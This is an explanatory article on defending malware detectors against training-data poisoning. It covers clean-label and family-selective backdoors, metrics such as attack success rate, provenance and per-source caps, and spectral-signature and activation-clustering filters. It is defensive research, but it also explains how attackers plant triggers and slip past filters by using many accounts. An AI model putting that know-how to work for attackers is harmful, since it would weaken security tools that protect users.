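# Detecting and Filtering Poisoned Samples in Malware Training Sets

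## Poisoned training samples and the measures used to judge a defence

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. In malware detection, the attacker plants or alters files, called poisoned samples, in the collection a security company uses to train its detector, so that the detector makes a mistake the attacker can use. The mistake is usually caused by a backdoor, a learned weakness that makes the detector give the attacker's chosen answer, in practice "benign", whenever a file contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The detector works about as well as one trained on clean data when the trigger is absent, so defenders need special methods to find poisoned samples before training and backdoors after it.

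Most of the research concerns static analysis detectors, which examine a file without running it. Security products use them as a first line of defence because they can stop a malicious program before it starts.

### From collected files to a retrained detector

A commercial detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Benign software, or goodware, is harder to cover than malware because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones and the output of different compilers. Companies therefore take files from threat-intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal, which runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus products. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that any internet user can submit a file to such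 services, and that antivirus firms also gather samples from millions of customers' machines. An attacker can thus reach the training set without breaking into anything. Some companies add a trusted set, a small number of files whose origin and labels they have verified themselves.

No team can inspect millions of files by hand, so the labels come from antivirus verdicts, and the rule for turning verdicts into a label varies. In *EMBER*, a data set of Windows programs, Anderson and Roth (2018) labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 vendors flagged it and benign only if none did, which they concede makes the data set relatively easy. For Android apps, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, required only two of ten scanners to flag an app as malicious. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, required detections from five products with no known tie, such as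 a shared scanning engine. They labelled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission.

Software then turns each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length row of numbers; the space of all such rows is the feature space. For a Windows program, the EMBER code reads sizes, version numbers and other fields from the file's headers, counts how often each byte value occurs, and lists the system functions that the program imports. Because function names vary endlessly, the code uses the "hashing trick", in which a hash function assigns each name to one of 1,024 numbered bins and the vector records the bins. Two unrelated names can land in the same bin. The second version of the format produces 2,381 numbers per file, and the third produces 2,568. For Android apps, Arp and colleagues collected about 545,000 distinct strings, such as permissions,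 calls to sensitive functions and network addresses, and recorded a 1 for each string present in an app and a 0 for each one absent. Nearly all of an app's entries are 0.

Research on poisoning often uses two types of model, gradient-boosted decision trees and neural networks. Researchers usually train the first type with the LightGBM library, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors that remain. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests to single features, and the final score is the sum over all trees. A neural network passes the whole feature vector through successive layers of weighted sums. Severi and colleagues built a four-layer network, EmberNN, and compared it with LightGBM on clean EMBER data. EmberNN wrongly flagged 0.67% of benign files and missed 1.11% of malware, against 1.12% and 1.67% for LightGBM. The choice of model also matters to a defender because several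 well-known poison filters compare samples using a network's internal activations, which tree models don't have.

Software and malware change over time, a process called concept drift, so an older model loses accuracy even if nobody attacks its training. Companies therefore retrain their models on fresh samples. Arp and colleagues found that their detector struggled with a malware family missing from its training set, but that adding ten samples of the family raised average detection by more than 25 percent. An attacker relies on this same sensitivity to a few new files, and has another chance to insert poisoned samples each time a model is retrained.

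### The data sets that recur

Five collections supply most of the experiments.

- EMBER 2018, from the security company Elastic, holds features from one million Windows programs, chosen to be harder to classify than those of the 2017 edition.
- EMBER2024 covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, which first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024.
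- Drebin pairs 5,560 malicious Android apps with 123,453 benign ones, all from 2010 to 2012.
- AndroZoo is a growing archive of Android apps, 27,429,858 of them in June 2026, with verdicts from tens of antivirus products.
- Contagio (2013), a blog that shares malware samples, posted 16,800 clean and 11,960 malicious files for research, and poisoning studies use its PDFs.

The name EMBER is ambiguous. Severi and colleagues used the 2017 files with 2,351 features, while later work often uses the 2018 files, and Elastic warns that the two editions were selected by different rules. A filter's scores on the two are not directly comparable. *Evaluating Representativeness in PDF Malware Datasets* (Liu, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) examines Contagio, and the summary in IEEE DataPort's *PDF files* reports biases that could make models built on that dataset unreliable.

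### What the attacker controls and what the defender can see

In label-flipping, the attacker gives a training sample a false label, for example by having malware recorded as benign. This requires some control over the labelling, which Severi and colleagues consider out of reach when the labels come from a pool of independent antivirus engines. A defender can catch a flipped label because it doesn't match the file, and a later scan, a second set of scanners or a run in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) will show the mismatch. Early labels can also be wrong without any tampering. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first and that enough products detected later. A company that labelled files on the day they arrived would have recorded all of them as benign.

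Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. The attacker takes a benign program, changes it so that its feature vector contains the trigger, and submits it. Antivirus engines label it benign. After enough such files have entered the training set, the model associates the trigger with goodware, and the attacker releases malware that carries the same trigger. The attacker controls the contents of a few files but not the labels or the training. Severi and colleagues ran modified goodware in a sandbox to see whether the changes would give it away. Every file they had managed to modify kept its benign verdict, and two commercial antivirus engines did not change any goodware labels. Checking labels therefore does not help against this attack. The remaining evidence is a statistical pattern, in which a group of benign files share an odd combination of feature values. Severi and colleagues chose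 the trigger's features with a feature-attribution method, which scores how far each feature pushes a prediction towards malware or goodware. An attack of this type is called an explanation-guided backdoor.

Yang and colleagues observed that malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware, so they designed a family-selective backdoor. Its clean-label trigger works only in combination with traits that the attacker's own malware family already shares. Malware from that family passes as benign when it carries the trigger, while other malware with the same trigger is still detected. The attacker has no more control than in an ordinary clean-label attack. The defender has less evidence, because even if they found the trigger and tested it on a random batch of malware, they would see almost no effect.

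### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Before release, a company tests a new model on files held out of training. Let *F* be a model trained on clean data and *F*<sub>b</sub> the backdoored one. The attacker wants *F*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) = *F*(*x*) for every ordinary file *x*, and *F*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) = benign for malware with the trigger. A test on ordinary files checks only the first condition, so it would not reveal a successful backdoor. Availability poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, would show up in such a test.

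Holding out part of the incoming feed for testing does not help reveal a backdoor. Any poisoned goodware in the held-out part is labelled "benign", and the backdoored model also classifies it as benign, so those files count as correct predictions.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, trained LightGBM models on a sample of EMBER 2018 with 1% of it poisoned, and varied how they set the trigger's values and which benign files they altered. Between about 6% and 99% of the triggered malware evaded detection, depending on the variant. Accuracy on clean files stayed between 97.59% and 97.99%, so a tester could not have used it alone to tell the weakest backdoor from the strongest. The false alarm rate is not much more useful. Severi and colleagues saw it rise by less than 0.1 percentage points on LightGBM and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on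 EmberNN, which a company could easily attribute to the new training data.

### The measures

Papers on poisoning use a small set of ratios, some for the filter and some for the model that comes out of training.

| Measure | Calculation | Better for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | poisoned samples ÷ all training samples | lower |
| Poison recall | poisoned samples removed ÷ all poisoned samples | higher |
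| Filter precision | poisoned samples removed ÷ all samples removed | higher |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | triggered malware that a clean model detects and the poisoned model calls benign ÷ triggered malware | lower |
| Accuracy on triggered malware | triggered malware still detected ÷ triggered malware | higher |
| False positive rate | benign files called malicious ÷ all benign files | lower |

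*Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) gives 600,000 as the number of labelled training samples in EMBER 2018. At a poison rate of 1%, a training set of that size would hold 6,000 poisoned samples. If a filter removes 15,000 samples and 4,500 of them are poisoned, its poison recall is 4,500 ÷ 6,000, or 75%, and its precision is 4,500 ÷ 15,000, or 30%. The filter has removed 10,500 clean samples and left 1,500 poisoned ones in the set.

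Neither ratio means much alone. A filter that deleted the entire training set would have a recall of 100%. A filter that deleted samples at random would have a precision of about 1%, the poison rate, so a precision of 30% is thirty times better than chance. If the set is half malware and half goodware and the attack is clean-label, all the poison is among the 300,000 benign samples and makes up 2% of them. Searching only that half is slightly easier, so the precision of a filter that does so should be compared with 2%.

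A filter with 75% recall may still leave enough poisoned samples for the attack to work. The 1,500 it misses are about 0.25% of the training set, and at that rate the strongest attack that Severi and colleagues tried on LightGBM brought detection of triggered malware below 50%. That result is close to a worst case, because the attacker could set feature values freely without having to build working programs around them. It still shows why recall has to be read together with the retrained model's behaviour. Calculating recall or precision also requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so researchers can do it because they planted the poison themselves, but a company filtering a live feed cannot.

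Results for the finished model are the easiest to misread because papers use opposite measures. Some papers, including that of Utomo and colleagues, report the attack success rate (ASR), which is low when the defence works. Severi and colleagues instead report the backdoored model's accuracy on triggered malware, which is low when the attack works. If a clean model detects 1,000 triggered files and the backdoored model calls 800 of them benign, the ASR is 80% and the accuracy is 20%. Severi and colleagues report an accuracy below 3% at a 1% poison rate, which corresponds to an ASR above 97%. A table entry of 0.99 can therefore mean that the defence almost always worked or almost always failed, depending on which measure the column reports.

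The conversion is exact only when both measures count the same files. Severi and colleagues start from malware that the clean model detected, so their baseline is 100%. Read literally, the definition in Utomo and colleagues divides by all triggered malware, including any that the clean model misses. If the clean model detects 950 of 1,000 triggered files and the backdoored model misses 760 of those 950, the ASR is 80% on the first count and 76% on the second. Either way, the definition should refer to a clean model, because writing benign-looking values into malware can fool even an unpoisoned detector, and that effect should not be attributed to the training data.

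The false positive rate measures how often a detector flags clean files as malware. Arp and colleagues considered a rate of 1%, or one false alarm per 100 installed apps, acceptable because the average American phone had 41 apps in 2012. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. A detector can always catch more malware by accepting more false alarms, so a detection rate is informative only alongside its false positive rate. Joyce and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) repeats the claim by the original EMBER model's makers that it detects more than 92.99% at under 0.1%, which is a stricter setting but on older and easier files. Papers on filters also use "false positives" to mean clean samples that the filter removed from the training set,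 of which there were 10,500 in the example above.

An ASR computed over all malware hides a family-selective backdoor. If the protected family supplies 50 of 1,000 triggered test files, and all 50 evade detection while the rest are detected, the overall ASR is 5% but the family's ASR is 100%. Computing the ASR for each family solves this only where the test set has enough files from each. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families in EMBER2024, of which 3,124 have five files or fewer in the training and test sets combined.

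## Recording where samples came from and weighting them by trust

Filters measure features of files that an attacker may have written. The account that submitted a file and the date it arrived are harder to fake, because the platform that receives the file records them. Provenance is the record of such facts for each sample and its label, and it lets a defender sort files without relying on their features. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, explains that ordinary filters look for outliers because a poisoned sample must differ from the rest of the training set to have an effect. Methods that use provenance instead assume that an attacker controls only some of the sources.

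### What to record about each file

A company often cannot recover these facts later, so it has to save them when the file arrives. Five fields are the most useful.

| Field | What it helps a defender find | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes | The same file arriving from several submitters, or a stored copy that someone has altered | One changed byte gives a new hash, so variants of a file look unrelated |
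| Submitter or feed | All files from one account, to test or remove together | One person can open many accounts |
| First-seen date | A burst of similar files within a few days | Slow submissions don't form a burst |
| Code signer, the publisher whose digital signature the program carries | Files from publishers with a long history, which deserve more trust | Many honest programs have no signature, and thieves sometimes steal signing keys |
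| Source and date of the label | Labels from one scanner, or from before a given date, that need a new scan | A clean-label attack leaves nothing to correct |

Recording only "VirusTotal" as the source of every file obtained there is too coarse, because it puts millions of unrelated files into one group. A company should record the account behind each submission if the feed supplies it, or a broader detail such as the country if not.

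Each label needs its own recorded source and date. Labels can be wrong at first, and the date lets a company find early labels and re-scan those samples. MITRE's *Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also describes attackers who alter labels at an outside labelling service. A company that knows which service supplied each label can discard the compromised service's labels and keep the rest.

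An incident in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) shows how useful these fields can be. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. The researchers found that someone had used a tool to make mutated copies of a single file. According to an early version of the record, in Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study*, several vendors began to classify the copies as the ransomware family even though most of them would not run. The files were labelled as malware, so this was not a clean-label backdoor, and the ATLAS account gives no measured effect on any detector. But arrival times and compile times were enough to link the files. Arrival time is the better evidence,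 because the compile time is stored in the file and the attacker could have changed it.

An intruder could also edit the provenance record. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) proposes cryptographic protection for the training data, the training software, the finished model and the test set. Protecting the test data matters because the filters below rate every source by its effect on a trusted set. Authentication shows that a file has not changed since somebody vouched for it, but not that the file was harmless to begin with, so poisoned goodware from a registered account would pass.

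### Testing all the files from one source together

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned provenance into a filter. The team, at IBM Research, wanted to protect systems that regularly retrain on data from many devices or accounts. Their method needs a trusted set and one provenance field, such as the submitter, that is likely to separate the attacker's samples from other people's. It has five steps:

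1. Set the trusted samples aside and divide the rest into groups, one per source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted samples and another on all of them except the first group.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, delete the group.
5. Repeat with the next group, using the samples that remain.

Let *D* be the untrusted samples still in use, *G* one group, and *A*(*S*) the trusted-set accuracy of a model trained on *S*. The method deletes *G* when *A*(*D* without *G*) > *A*(*D*). The rule requires no minimum improvement, so it can delete a clean group because removing it happened to fix the model's prediction on one trusted sample. A company using the method would probably want to set a minimum.

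Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated network in which compromised devices sent only poisoned points. The model was a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier. In one test, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied 1,000 synthetic points, of which 200 were poisoned, and the attack reduced average accuracy by about 20%. With 280 trusted points, the filter brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on legitimate points. With fewer than 120 trusted points, it was no better than no defence. In a second test, on images of handwritten 4s and 0s, 150 trusted points were enough for the filter to nearly match perfect detection.

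The filter sometimes lowered accuracy. When each device sent 50 points and 10% of the devices were compromised, average accuracy was 85.79% without a defence and 83.43% with the filter. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that the number of points in a group must be chosen carefully, because wrongly deleting an honest group can do a lot of damage. With 100 points per device, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised, because both models in each comparison had then learned mostly from poisoned data.

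Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for companies with no trusted set. It splits each source's samples at random between a training half and a test half. When the method tests a source, it removes that source's samples from both halves so that the source's own poison can't influence the result. In a demonstration with 200 legitimate points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison only from the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the filter would have kept the bad source. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. Without provenance, a defender would not know which test points to leave out.

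### Testing one sample at a time

The group test developed from Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a method designed for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno et al., 2008). To test a message, RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trains the filter with and without the tested message, and counts the change in errors on the validation set. It repeats this five times and rejects the message if it adds many errors on average.

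RONI worked very well against a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words so that the filter starts blocking normal mail. Every attack message caused the filter to misjudge, on average, at least 6.8 more of the legitimate validation messages. Among 120 ordinary spam messages, the most harmful caused 4.4 more errors on average. A threshold between those values caught every attack message and rejected none of the ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and its training sets had only 20 messages, which made the effect of a single message easy to see.

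Grouping by source makes the effect of poison easier to detect when no single sample does much harm. It also needs fewer training runs, roughly one per source instead of at least one per sample. Suppose a company has 600,000 files from 1,000 submitters, and one full training run takes ten minutes. Testing every submitter would take about a week, and testing every file would take more than eleven years. Nelson and colleagues kept RONI's computation low by training on only 20 messages, but a set that small is unlikely to represent the thousands of malware families a detector has to recognise.

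Baracaldo and colleagues compared their group filter with a calibrated version of RONI. The group filter usually produced the more accurate model, but RONI did better in some cases with few compromised devices. In the case above where the group filter reduced accuracy, RONI raised it to 89.04%.

### Why a backdoor passes both tests

Both tests measure accuracy on ordinary samples, which a successful backdoor barely changes. A trusted set of ordinary files contains no malware with the attacker's trigger, so *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D* without *G*) are almost the same whether or not *G* is poisoned, and the decision to keep *G* depends on chance.

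A poisoned group of samples may look useful. In a clean-label attack, the attacker's files are real benign programs with correct labels, so a detector can learn from them. If removing them lowers accuracy slightly, a rule that judges groups by their effect on accuracy will keep them.

Nelson and colleagues found the same limit in their spam experiments. In what they called a focused attack, the attacker sends spam containing words from one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter blocks the email when it arrives. RONI could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam, because the target email was not among the messages it used for testing. Malware with a secret trigger is likewise missing from the trusted set, because a defender would need to know the trigger to add it. Baracaldo and colleagues did not claim to stop backdoors; their threat model covers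 an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy.

Grouping by source can still help against a backdoor if the defender compares features instead of accuracy. In the earlier example of a 600,000-file training set, the 6,000 poisoned files make up only 2% of the goodware. If ten accounts sent all the poisoned files and little else, those files make up nearly all the goodware from those accounts, and a combination of feature values they share is much easier to notice.

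### Limiting how much one source can supply

Capping each source's share of the training set limits poisoning without requiring the defender to recognise poisoned samples. If no source may supply more than a share *c*, an attacker who controls *s* sources can supply at most *s* × *c* of the set, so reaching a poison rate *p* takes at least *p* ÷ *c* sources. With a cap of 0.1%, for example, reaching 1% takes at least ten sources.

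The cap on each source has to be low enough for the smallest attack that could succeed, which may poison well under 1% of the training set. Severi and colleagues' strongest attack still worked at 0.25%, a share that an attacker could reach with only three sources under a 0.1% cap. The table applies several caps to a training set of 600,000 files.

| Cap per source | Files allowed per source | Sources needed for 1% poison | Sources needed for 0.25% poison | Fewest sources that can fill the set |
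|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 6 | 1,000 | 250 | 100,000 |

The last column shows the drawback of a strict cap. A company with fewer than 1,000 sources cannot build a training set that meets a 0.1% cap, and a company that counts each feed as one source may have only a handful of sources. This is another reason to record individual submitters.

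Applying the cap separately to malware and goodware makes it stricter against clean-label attacks. If each source may supply at most 0.1% of the 300,000 benign files, or 300 files, an attacker who needs 6,000 poisoned benign files needs 20 sources instead of ten.

Deleting files above the cap wastes data, so a company may prefer to keep all of a source's files and give each one less weight in training. LightGBM and neural networks both accept a weight for each sample. If a source supplies *n* files and *n* is larger than the cap *C*, each file gets a weight of *C* ÷ *n*. With a cap of 600, each file from a source that supplies 6,000 counts as a tenth of a file. This keeps the variety in the source's files while limiting their total influence.

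The company can also multiply each weight by a trust value *t* between 0 and 1. With illustrative values of 1 for a publisher with a long record and 0.25 for a new account, a new account at the 600-file cap would count as at most 150 files. If the weights in the whole set add up to 600,000, an attacker using only new accounts would need at least 40 of them to supply 1% of the total weight. However, 6,000 poisoned files at a tenth of the normal weight may not do the same damage as 600 at full weight, so a company would have to test that on its own model.

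### Attackers with many accounts

Ten sources are a small obstacle if each source is an account that anyone can open. Using many accounts also weakens the group test. If ten accounts each supply 0.1% of the training set and all their samples are poisoned, removing one account leaves nine tenths of the poison in place. The models trained with and without that account then behave almost identically, so the filter may keep all ten. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

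One suggested variant might help. The defender trains a model on part of the trusted set, adds the files from one source, and checks whether performance gets worse on the rest of the trusted set. Poison from other sources cannot hide the effect because it is not in the training data. The method needs a large trusted set, and it would still miss a backdoor.

It is better to apply the cap to signing certificates or paying customers, because a certificate or a paid subscription costs an attacker more than an account. A company can also give new accounts no weight until they have a history, or merge accounts that behave alike and apply one cap to the group. It could have grouped the McAfee samples by their identical compile time and close arrival dates, however many accounts had sent them. For near-duplicates in general, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency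 and partner agencies, recommends fuzzy matching, hashing and clustering.

The same guidance recommends a consensus rule for data from the open web. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. A similar rule for software would accept a program as goodware for training only after it has appeared on many unrelated customers' machines. This rule would be harder to defeat by creating new accounts, but it would exclude a lot of legitimate software.

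Delaying the use of new data also helps. The agencies describe attackers who edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, and they recommend measures that force an attacker to control the data for longer. A malware team could hold new submissions for a month before training and avoid publishing its cut-off dates. Joyce and colleagues waited 30 days before accepting a benign label, and the same wait would give scanners time to correct their verdicts and the defender time to notice a burst of submissions.

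### Honest sources with few files

Rules that reward popularity and long history penalise new and unusual software. A program written for one company may come from a single submitter, appear on only that company's machines and have no signature. A consensus rule would exclude it from the training set, so the detector would be more likely to flag such programs as malware.

The cap does not affect small sources, since a publisher with 12 files is far below a 600-file limit. But a trust value of 0.25 reduces those 12 files to the weight of three, and the group test may remove them completely. If the trusted set contains nothing similar, keeping the files cannot improve accuracy on it, and the test will delete them if accuracy happens to rise by chance without them.

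Small groups of malware samples can also be valuable. For example, ten samples of a new family improved Arp and colleagues' detector. If a new account had supplied all ten, the trust value above would have given them a combined weight of 2.5 samples.

One solution is to apply the trust value only to files labeled benign. Clean-label backdoors of the kind discussed here put their poison in goodware, so new malware families can keep their full weight. Rare goodware still loses influence on the model. To reduce this loss, a company can set low-trust files aside instead of deleting them, and use them once an analyst has checked them or an unrelated source has supplied the same file. The company can estimate the remaining effect by training with and without the rule and comparing false alarms on software from small publishers.

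### What official guidance asks for

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, supply a common vocabulary for attacks and mitigations on behalf of the US standards institute NIST. The joint guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK has practical instructions for handling data. It asks organisations to:

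- log where data came from and the path it takes through the system, in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes;
- compute hashes of the data and discard downloads that no longer match;
- have each person who revises the data sign the revision, and store the new version as a separate entry;
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and abort the run if the check fails;
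- check that metadata is complete and consistent before training.

A malware team could adopt all of this, but most of it guards against changes made after collection. A hash check catches a file that somebody replaced after the curator listed it, but not a program that was already poisoned when submitted. The advice to use only authoritative sources where possible is also hard for malware teams to follow, because they need files from the places where attackers operate.

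NSA and its partners also give a rule for telling poisoning from data drift, their name for gradual change in the input data. Slow changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule could mislead for a malware detector, because a clean-label backdoor causes almost no visible change and a new malware family can cause a sudden one. The guidance's own examples of drift include a new type of malware that an antivirus product does not recognise.

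The July 2026 version of ATLAS advises organisations to keep a detailed history of their datasets, including each dataset's source and every modification. It also recommends an AI bill of materials, a full list of the components that went into a system. Both entries describe whole datasets, so an organisation could satisfy them by recording only that it bought a feed on a certain date. It would then be unable to separate one submitter's files from another's. Another ATLAS entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data*, recommends filtering data before training, and repeatedly for models that continue to learn.

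### Use by security companies

There is little public evidence that security companies filter or weight their training data by source. VirusTotal (2025) describes how the security company Acronis mapped an attack campaign by combining searches for legal keywords with a filter on the submitter's country. This confirms that submitter data is available and useful to customers, but Acronis used it to hunt for threats, not to clean a training set.

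IBM applied for a patent on provenance-based defences, which the US patent office published in 2020 as *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues). The application shows commercial interest, but not that anyone uses the method. Some companies may keep their rules private, because an attacker who knows the cap per account can work out how many accounts to open.

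No one appears to have published measurements of source-based filtering, caps or trust weights on malware training data, so their poison recall, filter precision and the false alarms they cause on rare software are unknown.

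## Running the standard filters: spectral signatures, activation clustering and isolation forest

Researchers who test filters on poisoned malware data mostly use spectral signatures, activation clustering and isolation forest. These filters compare the contents of samples, so they need no record of who sent them. The first two came out of work on neural networks in 2018, while isolation forest is an older, general method for finding unusual points in data. All three assume that poisoned samples are a minority and differ measurably from clean ones.

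A toy data set of ten files labelled benign, with two features each, is enough to follow each method by hand. Files A to H are clean. The attacker planted P and Q and gave both the value 6 on feature 1. Each feature has a mean of 2, and the last column holds the spectral score explained below.

| File | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 minus mean | Feature 2 minus mean | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
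| A | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P | 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 16 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, observed that poisoned samples stretch the data of their class in one direction. Their filter finds that direction and removes the samples that lie furthest along it:

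1. Train a network on the whole training set, poison included, and record each sample's representation, the row of numbers that one of the later layers produces for it.
2. Take the samples *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> of one class and subtract their mean *m* from each.
3. Find the top singular vector *v*, the direction of length 1 for which the sum of ((*x*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) · *v*)² over all samples is largest.
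4. Give each sample the score *s*<sub>i</sub> = ((*x*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) · *v*)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
6. Repeat for every class and retrain the network from scratch.

In the toy data, the squared deviations sum to 44 on feature 1 and 16 on feature 2. The products of the two deviations sum to 0, so the features are uncorrelated and *v* points along feature 1, which has the larger sum. Each file's score is therefore its squared deviation on feature 1. A defender who expects two poisoned files removes the three with the highest scores: P, Q and either A or B, which tie at 4. This removes both poisoned files and one clean file.

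The square root of the largest sum is the top singular value, about 6.6 in the toy example. It is a rough sign of poisoning if the defender knows its normal value for the class. When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled plane pictures to the bird class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the top singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

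The features' units also affect *v*. File size in bytes can vary by millions and a yes-or-no feature by at most 1, so on unscaled data *v* would point almost entirely along file size. Utomo and colleagues standardised the features before running the filters, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. No single feature can then dominate, and *v* picks out groups of features that vary together, as a trigger's features do when the attacker sets them all at once.

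### How far apart the clean and poisoned samples must be

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of the class, less than one half, and let *μ*<sub>c</sub> and *μ*<sub>p</sub> be the means of the clean and poisoned samples. Let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The groups are "spectrally separable" if

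‖*μ*<sub>c</sub> − *μ*<sub>p</sub>‖² ≥ 6*σ*² ÷ *ε*.

Clean and poisoned samples are separable if some cut-off on the distance from the overall mean, measured along *v*, has fewer than a share *ε* of the clean samples beyond it and fewer than a share *ε* of the poisoned samples within it. Removing the samples beyond this cut-off gives a poison recall above 1 − *ε* and a precision above 50%. The precision bound is no higher because the clean group is much larger, so even a small share of it can nearly equal the number of poisoned samples.

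The required distance grows as poison becomes scarcer. Tran and colleagues also proved a version for a finite training set, which replaces the 6 with 10, requires *ε* below one quarter and holds with at least 90% probability. This version requires more samples as the number of features or 1/*ε* grows.

| Poisoned share of the class | Squared distance required | Distance required | Distance required, finite version |
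|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60*σ*² | 7.7*σ* | 10*σ* |
| 1% | 600*σ*² | 24.5*σ* | 31.6*σ* |
| 0.1% | 6,000*σ*² | 77.5*σ* | 100*σ* |

Cutting the poison tenfold makes the required distance about 3.2 times longer. The reason is in how the variance adds up. Along any direction, the variance of the mixed class is

(1 − *ε*) × clean variance + *ε* × poisoned variance + *ε*(1 − *ε*) × (gap between the means)².

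On feature 1 of the toy data, the clean samples have variance 0.5, the poisoned samples have variance 0, and their means are 5 apart. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 + 0.16 × 25 = 4.4, of which 4 comes from the gap between the means. Feature 2 has a variance of only 1.6, so *v* points along feature 1.

Suppose that P and Q sit among 198 clean files with the same mean and variances as A to H, so that *ε* is 1%. The gap then adds only 0.0099 × 25, or about 0.25, to feature 1's variance, which falls to 0.74. Feature 2 has a variance of 1.74, so *v* switches to feature 2, where P and Q look ordinary and the filter misses them.

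The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the ten-file toy example, *σ*² is 1.75 and *ε* is 20%, so the lemma's condition is a squared distance of at least 52.5. The actual squared distance is 25, but the filter still works. The condition is pessimistic because the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the two groups and because Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants. The table is more useful for seeing how the difficulty grows than for judging whether the filter will work on a real data set.

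When poisoned files are scarce, one remedy is to sum the squared projections on several singular vectors instead of using only one. In the 200-file example, P and Q score about 25 when the next vector is included, while none of the kinds of clean file in the toy example score above about 4. With too many vectors, the score becomes distance from the mean, and ordinary outliers score high again.

### Activation clustering

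Baracaldo's group at IBM also worked on a filter for backdoors, since testing a source by its effect on accuracy cannot find them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network reaches the same answer for clean and poisoned samples by different routes. It recognises a clean sample by the normal features of its class and a poisoned one by the trigger, so the two should produce different activations. The steps are:

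1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample.
2. Group the activations by class and reduce each row to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as a few statistically independent signals. Distances between points become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
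4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

K-means searches for two centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It starts with two guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. If the toy run starts from A and P, files A to H form one cluster and P and Q form the other. The centres move to (1, 2) and (6, 2), no file changes cluster, and the run ends with clusters of eight and two.

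K-means always returns two clusters, even when the class is clean. Without P and Q, the split of the eight clean files with the lowest total puts A, C, E and G, which have low values on feature 2, in one cluster and B, D, F and H, which have high values, in the other. A defender who always removed the smaller cluster would delete clean samples from almost every class. Chen and colleagues therefore tried several ways to decide whether a split indicates poisoning.

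The check that needs the least compute compares the sizes of the two clusters in each class. In the original activation clustering tests on images and film reviews, k-means put over 99% of the poisoned samples in a cluster of their own, while clean classes often split close to 50/50. The defender flags the smaller cluster if its share of the class is below the largest poisoned share an attacker could plausibly reach.

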